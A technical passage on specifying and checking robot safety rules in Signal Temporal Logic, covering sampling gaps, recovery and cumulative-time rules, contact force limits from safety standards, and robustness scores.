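A robot's position changes continuously, and it can hit something between two readings as easily as at one. People who write safety requirements also think in seconds, since reaction times and braking distances depend on elapsed time. The 50 time steps that Sakano and colleagues allow a robot near an obstacle last five seconds at ten steps per second but one second at fifty. Speeding up the control loop therefore makes the limit stricter even if nobody rewrites it, while a limit in seconds stays the same.

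A mobile robot's sensors also run on their own clocks. A lidar, which measures distances with a laser, might deliver 10 readings per second, while wheel encoders, which count wheel rotations so that software can compute speed, might deliver 50. The braking rule d − v²/4 ≥ 0 needs the clearance d and the speed v at the same moment, and the sampled semantics needs one common clock. Using the lidar's clock discards four of every five speed readings, while using the encoders' clock means estimating four of every five clearances.

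Stale readings can cause large errors. If the robot accelerates at 2 m/s² from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s between two lidar scans, its stopping distance grows from 0.25 to 0.36 m. A checker that still uses the speed from the last scan underestimates the stopping distance by 11 cm. The dense semantics allows each signal its own timestamps and requires only that each have a value at every moment, but someone still has to supply the values between samples. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool works in simulation. They list the different timing and delays of physical sensors among the problems they must solve before it can evaluate physical robots.

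### Exact times and undecidable formulas

Dense time makes it much harder to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible signal satisfies it. Dokhanchi and colleagues check satisfiability when they search for formulas that are never true.

Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996), in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, showed that the difficulty comes from exact times. Their example is the requirement that every p be followed by a q precisely five time units later:

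$$\mathcal{G}\,(p \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[5,5]}\,q)$$

If a logic over dense time allows such windows, satisfiability is undecidable. No program can give the correct answer for every formula.

Exact time constraints make satisfiability undecidable over dense time because one unit of time can contain any number of events. A formula that requires every event to recur exactly one unit later copies the entire pattern of events from each unit into the next. Further formulas can allow small, controlled changes between copies, so that the pattern works like a computer memory that can grow without limit and the signals that satisfy the formulas record a computation. The proof uses this to encode a machine with two counters in a formula that is satisfiable exactly if the machine can return to a certain state infinitely often. No program can decide that for every machine. The construction fails over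 discrete time because one unit contains a fixed number of steps, which limits the size of the pattern. Satisfiability is decidable in that case.

In earlier work, Alur and Henzinger avoided the problem by reading time off a digital clock. The formula then requires p and q to lie five ticks apart, but the real interval can be as short as 4.1 units or as long as 5.9. A rule that counts a robot's time steps is imprecise in the same way. The 1996 paper keeps dense time and restricts the formulas instead. Its logic, MITL, rules out [5, 5] but allows "more than 4.9 and less than 5.1", or any narrower window that still has some width. Alur and colleagues proved that satisfiability in MITL is decidable, though the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. The memory grows only polynomially if every window starts at zero or has no upper end, as in the rule "recover within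 two seconds".

Despite the ban on exact times, MITL can still require the next q after each p to come exactly five units later, by requiring that no q occur before five units have passed and that one occur by then. This constrains one event at a time, so it cannot copy a whole pattern. The literature calls time "dense" because the proofs need only that there is always another moment between any two, and MITL formulas cannot distinguish real from rational time. The ban has almost no practical effect for robots, because nobody needs a robot to leave an obstacle exactly 2 seconds after approaching it, and few sensors could confirm that it had.

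### Checking one recording

Satisfiability concerns all possible signals, but a tester only has to check one recorded signal. Koll and colleagues start from the standard method, which fills in a table with one row for each reading and one column for each part of the formula. It works backwards from the last reading, computing each cell from cells already filled in. The work is proportional to n · m · c, where n is the number of readings, m the number of parts and c the largest number of readings in any window. A 60-second run at ten readings per second has n = 600, and the recovery rule has five parts (the G, the implication, the F and two predicates). Even if c is also 600, the method needs about 1.8 million elementary steps, which take a laptop a second or so. In SPECOLA, evaluating the formulas took about half a millisecond per control step, while the robot's policy took nearly 16 milliseconds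 to choose an action.

Exact times cause no difficulty in monitoring. Yamaguchi and colleagues' backward-looking version of the emergency-stop rule contains the window [1, 1], and a monitor evaluates it by looking up one earlier value. STL exists partly because monitoring is easier than verification. Nickovic writes in his thesis that verifying non-trivial continuous systems remains very difficult, and he turns to monitoring as a lighter technique. The practical obstacle to judging robots by STL formulas over dense time is therefore the missing readings between sensor samples, not undecidability.

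### How far clearance can fall unseen

A tester can often bound what happened between two readings if she knows how fast the signal can change. Suppose the robot drives at up to 1 m/s and the people around it walk at up to 1.5 m/s. The clearance then changes by at most L = 2.5 metres per second. Let $d_i$ and $d_{i+1}$ be neighbouring readings at times $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$, a period Δ apart. At any moment t between them,

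$$d(t) \ge d_i - L\,(t - t_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(t) \ge d_{i+1} - L\,(t_{i+1} - t).$$

The first line falls from the earlier reading and the second rises towards the later one. The lowest clearance compatible with both lies where they cross:

$$d_{\text{low}} = \frac{d_i + d_{i+1}}{2} - \frac{L\Delta}{2}$$

With Δ = 0.1 s, the last term is 2.5 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.125 m, so the clearance can drop by up to 0.125 m between two equal readings. If every reading in the run is at least 0.625 m, the clearance stayed at or above 0.5 m throughout.

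The formula also allows a finer test on each pair of neighbouring readings. Readings of 0.55 and 0.75 m average 0.65 m, so the clearance between them was at least 0.525 m, even though one reading is below 0.625 m. If every pair averages at least 0.625 m, the run satisfies the rule in dense time. A single reading below 0.5 m proves a violation, provided that the sensor is right. Any other run is undecided.

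The table gives the margin for L = 2.5 m/s at several sampling rates.

| Readings per second | Largest unseen drop | Lowest reading that still guarantees 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 10 | 0.125 m | 0.625 m |
| 20 | 0.0625 m | 0.5625 m |
| 50 | 0.025 m | 0.525 m |

Δ has to be the longest actual gap between consecutive measurements. If the lidar loses three scans in a row, the gap is 0.4 seconds and the clearance can drop by half a metre before the next measurement. Delays that vary between 0 and 50 milliseconds can stretch a gap of 0.1 seconds to as much as 0.15, which raises the margin from 0.125 to 0.1875 m. Measurement error adds to this margin.

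The bound is usually pessimistic, because it assumes an obstacle approaches at full speed and then instantly reverses. For the robot passing the table leg (L = 2 m/s, since the leg doesn't move), it allows a clearance as low as 0.4 m, but the true minimum was 0.49 m. In a corridor that leaves 0.6 m on either side, a robot that drives perfectly down the middle never reaches a reading of 0.625 m, so its run stays undecided. The tester can sample at least 12.5 times per second, which reduces the margin to 0.1 m or less. If she knows the corridor was empty, she can instead use L = 1 m/s, which reduces the margin at ten readings per second to 0.05 m.

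None of this helps with obstacles that the sensor does not see. If someone steps out from behind a pillar, the measured clearance can drop from four metres to half a metre between two scans, whatever L is, because the earlier scan missed the person. At half a metre, the 24 laser beams of Sakano and colleagues' robot are about 7 cm apart, and a chair leg can fit between them.

The clearance calculation follows the same pattern as a general result. According to *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, if a signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and its samples satisfy a formula robustly, meaning with a margin, then the continuous signal should satisfy the formula too. Here the condition on the dynamics is the speed limit L, and the margin is 0.125 m. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the general measure of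 that margin for formulas over signals whose values have a defined distance between them. Their sampling theorem lets a tester draw conclusions about continuous time from discrete samples, but she still has to find L. For a black-box policy, L has to come from the robot's physical limits and from assumptions about everything that moves around it.

A tester who has a mathematical model of the system can do better than a speed limit. In *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Wright and Stark (2020) start from differential equations and compute an envelope that provably contains the system's state at every moment, including between time steps. Their monitor then returns true, false or unknown for each point in time. They use an envelope because ordinary simulations are approximate and can be wrong at some moments even before anyone samples them. The method can't handle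 a learned policy that nobody can write down as equations.

### Shortening a recovery window

The two-second recovery rule needs a correction in time instead of distance. An excursion can begin just after a good reading, almost a full sampling period before the first bad one. With ten readings per second, the tester should therefore check the samples against a window of 1.9 seconds:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(d < 0.5 \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,\,1.9]}\,(d \ge 0.5)\big)$$

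The real clearance satisfies the two-second rule if every reading below 0.5 m is followed within 1.9 seconds by a reading of at least 0.5 m. If the clearance is below 0.5 m at time t, the next reading comes at most 0.1 seconds later. If that reading is at least 0.5 m, the robot has recovered. If it is below 0.5 m, a reading of at least 0.5 m follows within another 1.9 seconds, so the robot recovers no later than t + 2. The last moments of the recording need separate treatment because no later reading exists.

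This argument doesn't use L, because one good reading is enough to prove a recovery. L is needed to show that nothing went wrong between readings, which no finite number of readings can prove alone. If the rule also requires the robot to stay clear for a second after recovering, the inner G makes the distance margin necessary again, and readings of at least 0.625 m during that second are sufficient.

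At ten readings per second, a five-second limit is 50 steps, and the correction reduces it to 49. Without the correction, a passing log guarantees recovery only within 51 steps, or 5.1 seconds, but the difference hardly matters here. The sampling period matters more for short windows. The correction halves a 0.2-second limit, from two steps to one.

Sampling misses brief violations much more easily than sustained ones. An excursion longer than the sampling period always contains at least one reading, and at 10 Hz a robot that lingers near an obstacle for three seconds leaves about thirty bad readings in the log. Sampling therefore largely preserves the distinction Sakano and colleagues draw, as long as the recovery window spans many samples. A count of brief excursions is much less reliable, and so is a verdict of "no violation at all".

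The general theory is less help with rules like the recovery rule, which puts an F inside a G. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) examines to what extent samples capture a formula's meaning in continuous time, but its main results apply to formulas that do not nest temporal operators. Anyone writing a nested rule has to work out the correction for that formula or rely on more general theorems.

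### What tools put between the samples

A tool that evaluates formulas in dense time must assume values for the signal between samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library holds each reading constant until the next one arrives, which makes the signal piecewise constant. This suits commands and switches, because a motor command remains in force until the controller sends another. Other methods join neighbouring readings with straight lines, which suits positions and distances better. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* mentions such piecewise-linear signals as current practice where robots send each other their planned paths.

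Neither reconstruction can reveal a dip between readings, because a constant piece repeats a reading and a straight line stays between two readings. The lowest reconstructed clearance is therefore always the lowest reading. For the strict clearance rule, a dense-time monitor and a sampled one return the same verdict on the same log, and both pass the robot that came within 0.49 m of the table leg. "Dense-time" in a tool's description refers to how the tool treats timestamps, so a tester who wants to guard against dips between readings still has to add the margin.

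The choice of reconstruction does affect durations. Suppose the clearance reads 0.52 m at second 10.0, 0.4 m in every reading from 10.1 to 12.0, and 0.52 m again at 12.1. If each reading is held constant until the next, the excursion lasts from 10.1 to 12.1, exactly two seconds, and the run passes the two-second rule. If straight lines connect the readings, the clearance crosses 0.5 m at about 10.02 and again at about 12.08, so the excursion lasts roughly 2.07 seconds and the run fails. Unless the clearance briefly recovered between two readings, the real excursion lasted between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, so neither verdict is very reliable, and the test with the shortened window is right not to certify this run.

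### Robot studies that count in steps

Sakano and colleagues describe STL as "well-suited to dense-time systems such as mobile robots", but they model the robot in discrete steps and state their time limits as 50, 60 and 800 steps. Mensah and Kress-Gazit also introduce STL as a language for continuous signals, then define their signals over the natural numbers, with one observation per action. Their users may write windows in seconds, which the tool relates to steps through the length of the control interval. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) defines signals over all nonnegative real times but measures a formula's horizon in time steps. *TGPO* (2025), a method for training robots on STL tasks, avoids this mismatch by starting from a discrete-time system.

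How much this matters depends on the signal. A TurtleBot3 drives at about a quarter of a metre per second at most, and the obstacles in Sakano and colleagues' simulation stand still. At ten readings per second, its clearance could drop unseen by little more than 1 cm between samples, which is negligible beside a threshold of 0.5 m. On the physical robot they halved the speed, which also halves the unseen drop if the sampling rate is unchanged. Counting time in steps does no visible harm to their rule against lingering, except that it ties the rule to one control rate. The same rule on a delivery robot among pedestrians would need the margin.

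Contact forces are harder to handle because they can rise and fall within milliseconds, with no useful limit on their rate of change. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's simulated arm acts 20 times per second, so their monitor samples the force every 50 milliseconds. In the four stove runs that failed only because of a spike above 280 newtons, the spike appeared in a single observation. Other runs may have had shorter spikes between observations, and the kind of margin that works for clearance could not rule them out. A tester could close most of this gap by recording the highest force within each control step, since simulators commonly compute the physics in much finer steps.

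## How formulas separate brief, recovered violations from sustained ones

Runs A and B both violate the strict clearance rule because it allows no time for recovery. Below, "safe" denotes the predicate d ≥ 0.5, and time is dense.

### A deadline for recovery

The simplest addition is a deadline. Whenever the clearance is unsafe, it must be safe again within one second:

$$\mathcal{G}_{[0,59]}\,\big(\neg\text{safe} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{safe}\big)$$

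The outer window stops at 59 so that the horizon fits a 60-second run. As with the two-second deadline, run A passes and run B fails.

The implication is unnecessary because the window starts at zero and so includes the present moment. If the clearance is safe at time t, then $\mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{safe}$ already holds at t. If the clearance is unsafe at t, the implication requires $\mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{safe}$ to hold. The implication is therefore equivalent to $\mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{safe}$, and the rule shortens to $\mathcal{G}_{[0,59]}\mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}\,\text{safe}$. The shorter rule can still hold vacuously, but without the implication arrow a tester may forget to check for that.

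If the clearance changes continuously and the deadline is τ seconds, the rule fails exactly when some excursion below 0.5 m lasts longer than τ. The proof uses the fact that if a continuous clearance is below 0.5 m at some moment, it is also below 0.5 m shortly before and after.

The rule fails exactly when an excursion lasts longer than τ. If an excursion runs from s to e and lasts longer than τ, there is a moment t just after s for which t + τ still comes before e. The window from t to t + τ then contains no safe moment, so the F fails at t and the G fails too. Conversely, if the rule fails, then for some t the clearance is below 0.5 m throughout the window from t to t + τ, including both ends. By continuity it is still below 0.5 m shortly after t + τ, so the excursion lasts longer than τ. An excursion of exactly τ seconds passes because the clearance is back at 0.5 m by the end of any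 window that starts during it.

The recovery rule therefore compares the longest excursion in a run with a deadline. The longest excursion is 0.25 seconds in run A and 3 seconds in run B, so run A passes and run B fails for any deadline of at least 0.25 seconds and less than 3 seconds. A tester who logs the longest excursion of each run can determine the verdict for every possible deadline, which she can't do by checking a single formula. For this rule, STL makes the distinction that Sakano and colleagues want, but comparing longest excursions works just as well.

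### An instant in the safe zone

Let the clearance in run C be

$$d(t) = 0.5 - 0.1\,|\sin \pi t|.$$

In run C, the distance reaches 0.5 m for a single instant once per second and is lower at all other times. Each return to 0.5 m restarts the one-second count, and every excursion lasts exactly one second, so run C satisfies the one-second rule. Yet the robot is too close for the entire minute apart from 61 isolated instants.

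Sensor noise can also make a stationary robot appear to recover from a violation. Suppose the robot stands 0.49 m from a wall when the required distance is 0.5 m, and its readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. About 16% of the readings will be 0.5 m or more. At ten readings per second, the chance of at least one such reading in a given second is about 82%, and one is enough to count as a recovery.

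An engineer can close this loophole by requiring the robot to stay safe for h seconds:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\neg\text{safe} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,\tau]}\,\mathcal{G}_{[0,h]}\,\text{safe}\big)$$

Whenever the clearance is unsafe, a safe stretch of at least h seconds must begin within τ seconds. With τ = 2 and h = 1, run C fails because it contains no safe stretch of a full second. Run A passes because 4.75 safe seconds follow each dip, and run B still fails. On a 60-second run, the outer window has to end at second 57, so run A's last dip, at second 59, goes unchecked.

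Under the hold requirement, two excursions with less than h seconds of safety between them count as one episode, and the rule holds exactly when every episode lasts at most τ seconds. The proof is the same as for the plain recovery rule, with episodes in place of excursions. To handle noise, the engineer can also set the recovery threshold a little above the alarm threshold, so that the robot has to reach 0.55 m before the clock stops.

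The implication becomes necessary once the formula includes a hold. Without it, the rule would be $\mathcal{G}\mathcal{F}_{[0,\tau]}\mathcal{G}_{[0,h]}\,\text{safe}$, which also applies when the robot is safe. With τ = 2 and h = 1, a run with one 1.5-second excursion satisfies the original formula but violates the shortened one. Just under a second before the excursion, the robot is safe, but the next full safe second cannot begin until the excursion ends, nearly 2.5 seconds later. Dropping the implication reduces the longest permitted excursion from τ to τ − h, here from two seconds to one.

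### Two seconds out of three

Run D is alarming even though it satisfies the hold rule. For the whole minute, the clearance repeatedly falls below 0.5 m for two seconds and then recovers for one second. This pattern satisfies the rule with τ = 2 and h = 1, but the robot is too close for 40 of the 60 seconds.

In general, an episode of at most τ seconds comes before at least h seconds of safety, so in the long run the robot can be unsafe for a share of the time up to

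$$\frac{\tau}{\tau + h}.$$

Sakano and colleagues' rule against sharp turns gives a robot 50 steps to recover and requires the recovery to hold for 5 steps, so a robot can satisfy the rule while turning sharply for about nine tenths of the run.

A longer hold lowers the bound, but it is a clumsy way to limit total time below 0.5 m. To cap that time at 5% with a one-second deadline, h would have to be 19 seconds. Run A spends exactly 5% of its time below 0.5 m but would fail, because its dips come five seconds apart and would merge into a single 55-second episode. That may suit an engineer who objects to run A's regular dips, but one who only wants to cap the total needs a different method.

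### A floor on severity

The recovery and hold rules ignore how close the robot came. In run E the robot hits the obstacle at second 30, so the clearance is zero. It then backs away to more than 0.5 m within a second and keeps its distance afterwards, which satisfies both rules. To exclude such runs, the engineer adds a lower limit that the clearance may never cross, however briefly:

$$\mathcal{G}_{[0,60]}\,(d \ge 0.3) \;\wedge\; \mathcal{G}_{[0,57]}\,\big(\neg\text{safe} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathcal{G}_{[0,1]}\,\text{safe}\big)$$

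The table shows the five runs under each rule, with a two-second deadline throughout.

| Run | Always 0.5 m | Recovery within 2 s | Recovery and 1 s hold | Recovery, hold and 0.3 m floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: twelve dips of 0.25 s | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| B: one stay of 3 s | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| C: safe for an instant each second | violated | satisfied | violated | violated |
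| D: 2 s too close, 1 s clear, repeated | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| E: collision, then quick retreat | violated | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

For a moving robot, the braking condition d − v²/4 ≥ 0 may work better as a floor than a fixed distance. The engineer can also use several levels, for example allowing two seconds below 0.5 m, half a second below 0.4 m and no time below 0.3 m. Each level adds a recovery rule to the formula, joined by "and".

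The 0.3 m floor is an "always" rule on distance, so the sampling problem applies to it too. At ten readings per second among pedestrians, the margin is 0.125 m, so the floor is guaranteed only if every reading is at least 0.425 m. Run A dips to 0.4 m, so its verdict would be undecided at that rate.

### Scoring recovery and durability

Verdicts don't show how quickly a robot recovered or how long it stayed safe afterwards. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn both into a score. They start from lane keeping. A self-driving car that a neighbouring vehicle crowds may have to leave its lane for a moment, so "always stay in the lane" is the wrong requirement. They want the car to return quickly and then stay in the lane for as long as possible, and they call this resilience. For any STL formula φ, a recovery deadline α and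 a required duration β, they write

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \equiv \neg\varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\;\mathcal{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi.$$

The resilience formula is close to the hold rule, but with an until in place of the F. Because φ must stay false until the long satisfied stretch begins, that stretch has to start at the first moment of recovery. Suppose a robot is too close for 0.3 seconds, clear for 0.1, too close for another 0.3 and clear from then on. With a two-second deadline and a one-second hold, this run satisfies the hold rule. It violates the resilience formula evaluated at the start of the first excursion, because the first recovery lasted only 0.1 seconds. Chen and colleagues chose the stricter form so that it is always clear which recovery they are scoring.

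The score is a pair of numbers. The first is α minus the time until φ holds, and the second is how long φ then keeps holding, minus β. With α = β = 1 second, run A scores (0.75, 3.75) at the start of its first dip, because it recovers after 0.25 seconds and stays clear for 4.75. Run B scores (−2, 36) at second 20, because it recovers two seconds late and then stays clear for the remaining 37 seconds.

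By the usual comparison, neither pair is better, because run B wins on durability. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the signs first. A pair with two positive numbers beats a pair with one positive and one negative number, whatever their sizes, so run A wins. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) adopts this ordering to choose between control strategies, for example preferring (1, 1) to (−1, 2). When two pairs have the same signs and each is better in one respect, such as (2, 5) and (3, 3), the method keeps both. A formula that combines several resilience requirements can therefore have several scores, and someone still has to decide how to weigh speed of recovery against durability.

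In one of the two simulated case studies, a drone delivers packages to rooftops. It should stay at least 1.5 m from the nearest building, but it repeatedly comes closer while its load makes it spiral upwards. The flight lasts 130 seconds, and α and β are both four seconds. With the "always" inside the resilience formula, as in $R_{4,4}(\mathcal{G}(d \ge 1.5))$, the score is (−73.3, 48.7). "Always at least 1.5 m from now on" becomes true only at second 77.3, after the last violation, so all the violations count as one long failure. With the "always" outside, the score includes the pair (−0.25, 5.8) for second 8.4. The drone's longest stretch too close to a building lasted 4.25 seconds, a quarter of a second over the deadline, and was followed by 9.8 seconds at a sufficient distance. Only the version with the "always" outside shows that each violation was fairly short.

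That version has a defect, however. Chen and colleagues describe $\mathcal{G}\,R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)$ as applying the requirement to each recovery, but the G also evaluates the formula at moments when φ holds. At such a moment the until can only be satisfied on the spot, so φ has to hold for the next β seconds. Run A is safe at second 3.5 and dips at second 4, so with β = 1 it fails there. So does every run in which an excursion begins during the outer window. The formula then tolerates little more than a single excursion at the very start. Their own results contain a trace of this. The drone never exceeded its height limit of 120 m, yet the score for the limit is (4, −4), because at the last moment of the recording no time remains in which to show durability. As with the hold rule, an implication in front repairs most of this:

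$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\neg\varphi \rightarrow R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)\big)$$

Chen and colleagues define all this for numbered steps and expect the extension to continuous time to be straightforward. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025), a work on communication networks, uses the same pair of numbers for signals over real-valued time. The extension needs care with strict inequalities. Let φ be x > 0, as in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, and let x be continuous and start below zero. The until operator needs a first moment at which x is above zero. There is none, because x equals zero at the crossing, and every later moment with x > 0 has an earlier one. The resilience formula therefore fails in dense time, however fast x recovers. It works with x ≥ 0, because the crossing is then the first moment that satisfies φ.

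### Limits on total time

None of these formulas caps the total time in violation, which is what makes run D alarming. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, a new operator does this. $\mathcal{C}^{\tau}_{I}\,\varphi$ holds if φ is true for at least τ time units in total within the window I, whether in one piece or in many. To limit a violation, the engineer requires the opposite condition for the rest of the window. "Too close for at most 6 seconds in any minute" becomes "clear for at least 54 seconds in any minute":

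$$\mathcal{G}\;\mathcal{C}^{54}_{[0,60]}\,(d \ge 0.5)$$

Run D spends 40 seconds too close and fails. Runs A and B each spend 3 seconds too close and pass, so the cumulative limit alone doesn't distinguish them. An engineer who cares about both the total violation time and the longest single violation has to combine this rule with a recovery rule.

Their main example comes from the electricity grid. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the standard IEEE 1547-2018 limits the overvoltage that small power sources, such as solar installations, may cause. The voltage may never exceed twice its nominal peak. Above 1.7 times the peak, it may stay for 1.6 milliseconds in total in any one-minute window, above 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds, and above 1.3 times for 16 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, and the second of these limits becomes

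$$\mathcal{C}^{600000-16}_{[0,600000]}\,(v < 1.7).$$

The standard is structured like a clearance rule with a minimum and graded levels, except that it adds up the excursions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also mention the artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. Episodes of low blood sugar can each be brief and still occur too often.

They claim that no STL formula can express such limits, because STL has no operator that adds up time, and that their logic is therefore strictly more expressive than STL. For example, they say that no STL formula can separate a signal that is positive for 10 of 20 time units from one that is positive for 15.

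In their own setting the claim is wrong. They define the logic over numbered steps with bounded windows, and a bounded window contains finitely many steps, so a formula can list every way of reaching the required count. For "φ holds in at least two of the next three steps", counting the present one, the list has three entries:

$$\mathcal{C}^{2}_{[0,2]}\,\varphi \;\equiv\; (\varphi \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[1,1]}\varphi) \,\vee\, (\varphi \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[2,2]}\varphi) \,\vee\, (\mathcal{F}_{[1,1]}\varphi \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[2,2]}\varphi)$$

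This is an ordinary STL formula. What the new operator saves is length. "At least 4 of 7 steps" takes 35 alternatives, and the 1.7 limit from the grid standard takes about 10⁷⁹. Cleverer constructions are much shorter, but hardly anyone could read them. A limit on the entire remainder of a recording is easier to write. "At least three bad readings from now on" needs three nested F's:

$$\mathcal{F}\,\big(\text{bad} \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[1,\infty)}(\text{bad} \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[1,\infty)}\,\text{bad})\big)$$

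The negation of this formula allows at most two bad readings. At ten readings per second, limiting total violation time to 3 seconds over a whole run would take 31 nested F's. That formula would be clumsy, but a program could generate it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues give no proof for dense time, where a window contains infinitely many moments and no such list exists. They report that another logic, Signal Convolution Logic, is provably more expressive than the part of STL that has F and G but no until. Their claim still holds for full STL in dense time, as a short argument shows.

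Take two runs in which the clearance jumps between 0.4 and 0.6 m in a pattern that repeats every tenth of a second. Both start at 0.4 m. In run P the clearance is 0.4 m for the first hundredth of a second of each repetition, and in run Q for the first nine hundredths. Run P is unsafe 10% of the time and run Q 90%. Now take any STL formula whose time windows begin and end on multiples of a tenth of a second. Each part of it behaves in one of four ways. It is always true, never true, true exactly while the clearance is 0.4 m, or true exactly while it is 0.6 m. It also behaves the same way in both runs:

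- A predicate depends only on the clearance, which takes the same two values in P and Q.
- "Not" and "and" turn matching patterns into matching patterns.
- For an until, a window that is a single instant lands on the same point of the repetition, and any wider window covers at least one full repetition and so contains both values. If the first operand holds only at one of the two values, the until can reach no further than the next jump, and that jump comes within a tenth of a second in both runs.

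Both runs start at 0.4 m, so the whole formula has the same truth value at time 0 in both. A faster pattern gives the same result for finer windows. Therefore, over dense time, no STL formula with rational time bounds can require the robot to be clear for at least half of each minute.

No robot moves like run P or run Q, so this result matters little in practice. It is relevant to the comparison between STL and aggregate metrics, though. The share of time in violation is about the simplest aggregate metric, and STL over dense time needs an extra operator to limit it. Run D shows why someone might want such a limit.

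### The same line in safety standards

Safety standards also distinguish brief from sustained violations. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, separates two kinds of contact between a robot and a person. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, for example a hand against a table, and the person can't get away. In transient contact, the robot bumps into a body part that is free to move back.

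The limits are in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance document from the German statutory accident insurers, according to which ISO/TS 15066 took them over. For most of the body, the limit for a free impact is twice the limit for clamping:

| Body region | Clamping | Free impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |
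| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no multiplier |
| Face | 65 N | no multiplier |

The 140 and 280 newtons in Mensah and Kress-Gazit's contact rules match the limits for hands. There is no higher limit for brief contact with the head, and DGUV wants workplaces laid out to prevent any head contact.

Clamping can also begin with a blow. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021), a measurement protocol from a European robot-safety project, notes that the load on a crushed body part can have a transient and a quasi-static phase, depending on the robot's speed. DGUV judges the lasting force by the clamping limit and the initial peak by the limit for short contact. With f for the contact force on a hand, an engineer could write this as

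$$\mathcal{G}\,(f \le 280) \;\wedge\; \mathcal{G}\,\big(f > 140 \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,\tau]}\,\mathcal{G}_{[0,h]}\,(f \le 140)\big),$$

which is the clearance rule with a floor, turned upside down. DGUV's table supplies both forces but no value for τ. It draws the line by whether the person can escape, and the half second in Mensah and Kress-Gazit's rule has no counterpart there. Anyone who translates the limits into STL has to choose the duration and defend it.

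She also needs far better recordings than most simulations provide. DGUV asks for at least 1,000 force readings per second, because contact forces normally contain frequencies of up to 100 hertz. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's monitor takes 20 readings per second.

The factor of two has only weak support. The clamping pressure limits come from pain thresholds measured on 100 people, and the clamping force limits from a review of 180 publications on injury. The factor for impacts comes from two older papers, which DGUV considers conservative enough, though it has announced further research. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that works on these limits, found only a few studies of impacts and concluded that the available data were insufficient.

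The revised standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, keeps this distinction. According to the introduction of the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the revision incorporates most requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Annex M is titled "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact", and IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machinery safety, confirms that the standard contains force and pressure limits for both kinds. The annex is "informative", ISO's term for guidance rather than a requirement. The standard excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, such as a delivery robot in a shopping centre.

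ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), an unpublished draft report on contact with moving machine parts in general, sorts contacts by type and frequency into five groups, two for impulsive contacts, two for sustained or trapping contacts and one for sliding. Including frequency would separate a machine that bumps someone once from one that does so all day, much as a cumulative limit separates run A from run D.

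## Robustness scores and what they do not register

A verdict on an STL formula is yes or no. If the formula requires 0.5 m of clearance, a robot that passes a table leg at 0.501 m gets the same "satisfied" as one that stays two metres away from everything. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever it drops below −10. They plot two signals that obey this rule, one comfortably and one barely, and a little added noise makes the second one break it. They replaced the verdict with a signed number called robustness, which here does not mean resistance to attack. Its sign gives the verdict, and its size measures how far the signal can move before the verdict changes. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) develops several such measures, covering distance in both space and time.

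### Computing the score

A program builds the score of a formula from the scores of its parts. With ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t of a given run, the rules are

$$\rho(\mu(x)\ge 0,\,t) = \mu(x(t)), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) = -\rho(\varphi,\,t),$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t)=\min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\}, \qquad \rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\,t)=\max\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\},$$

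$$\rho(\mathcal{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)=\min_{t+a\le t'\le t+b}\rho(\varphi,t'), \qquad \rho(\mathcal{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)=\max_{t+a\le t'\le t+b}\rho(\varphi,t'),$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t)=\max_{t+a\le t'\le t+b}\min\Big\{\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\;\min_{t\le r<t'}\rho(\varphi_1,r)\Big\}.$$

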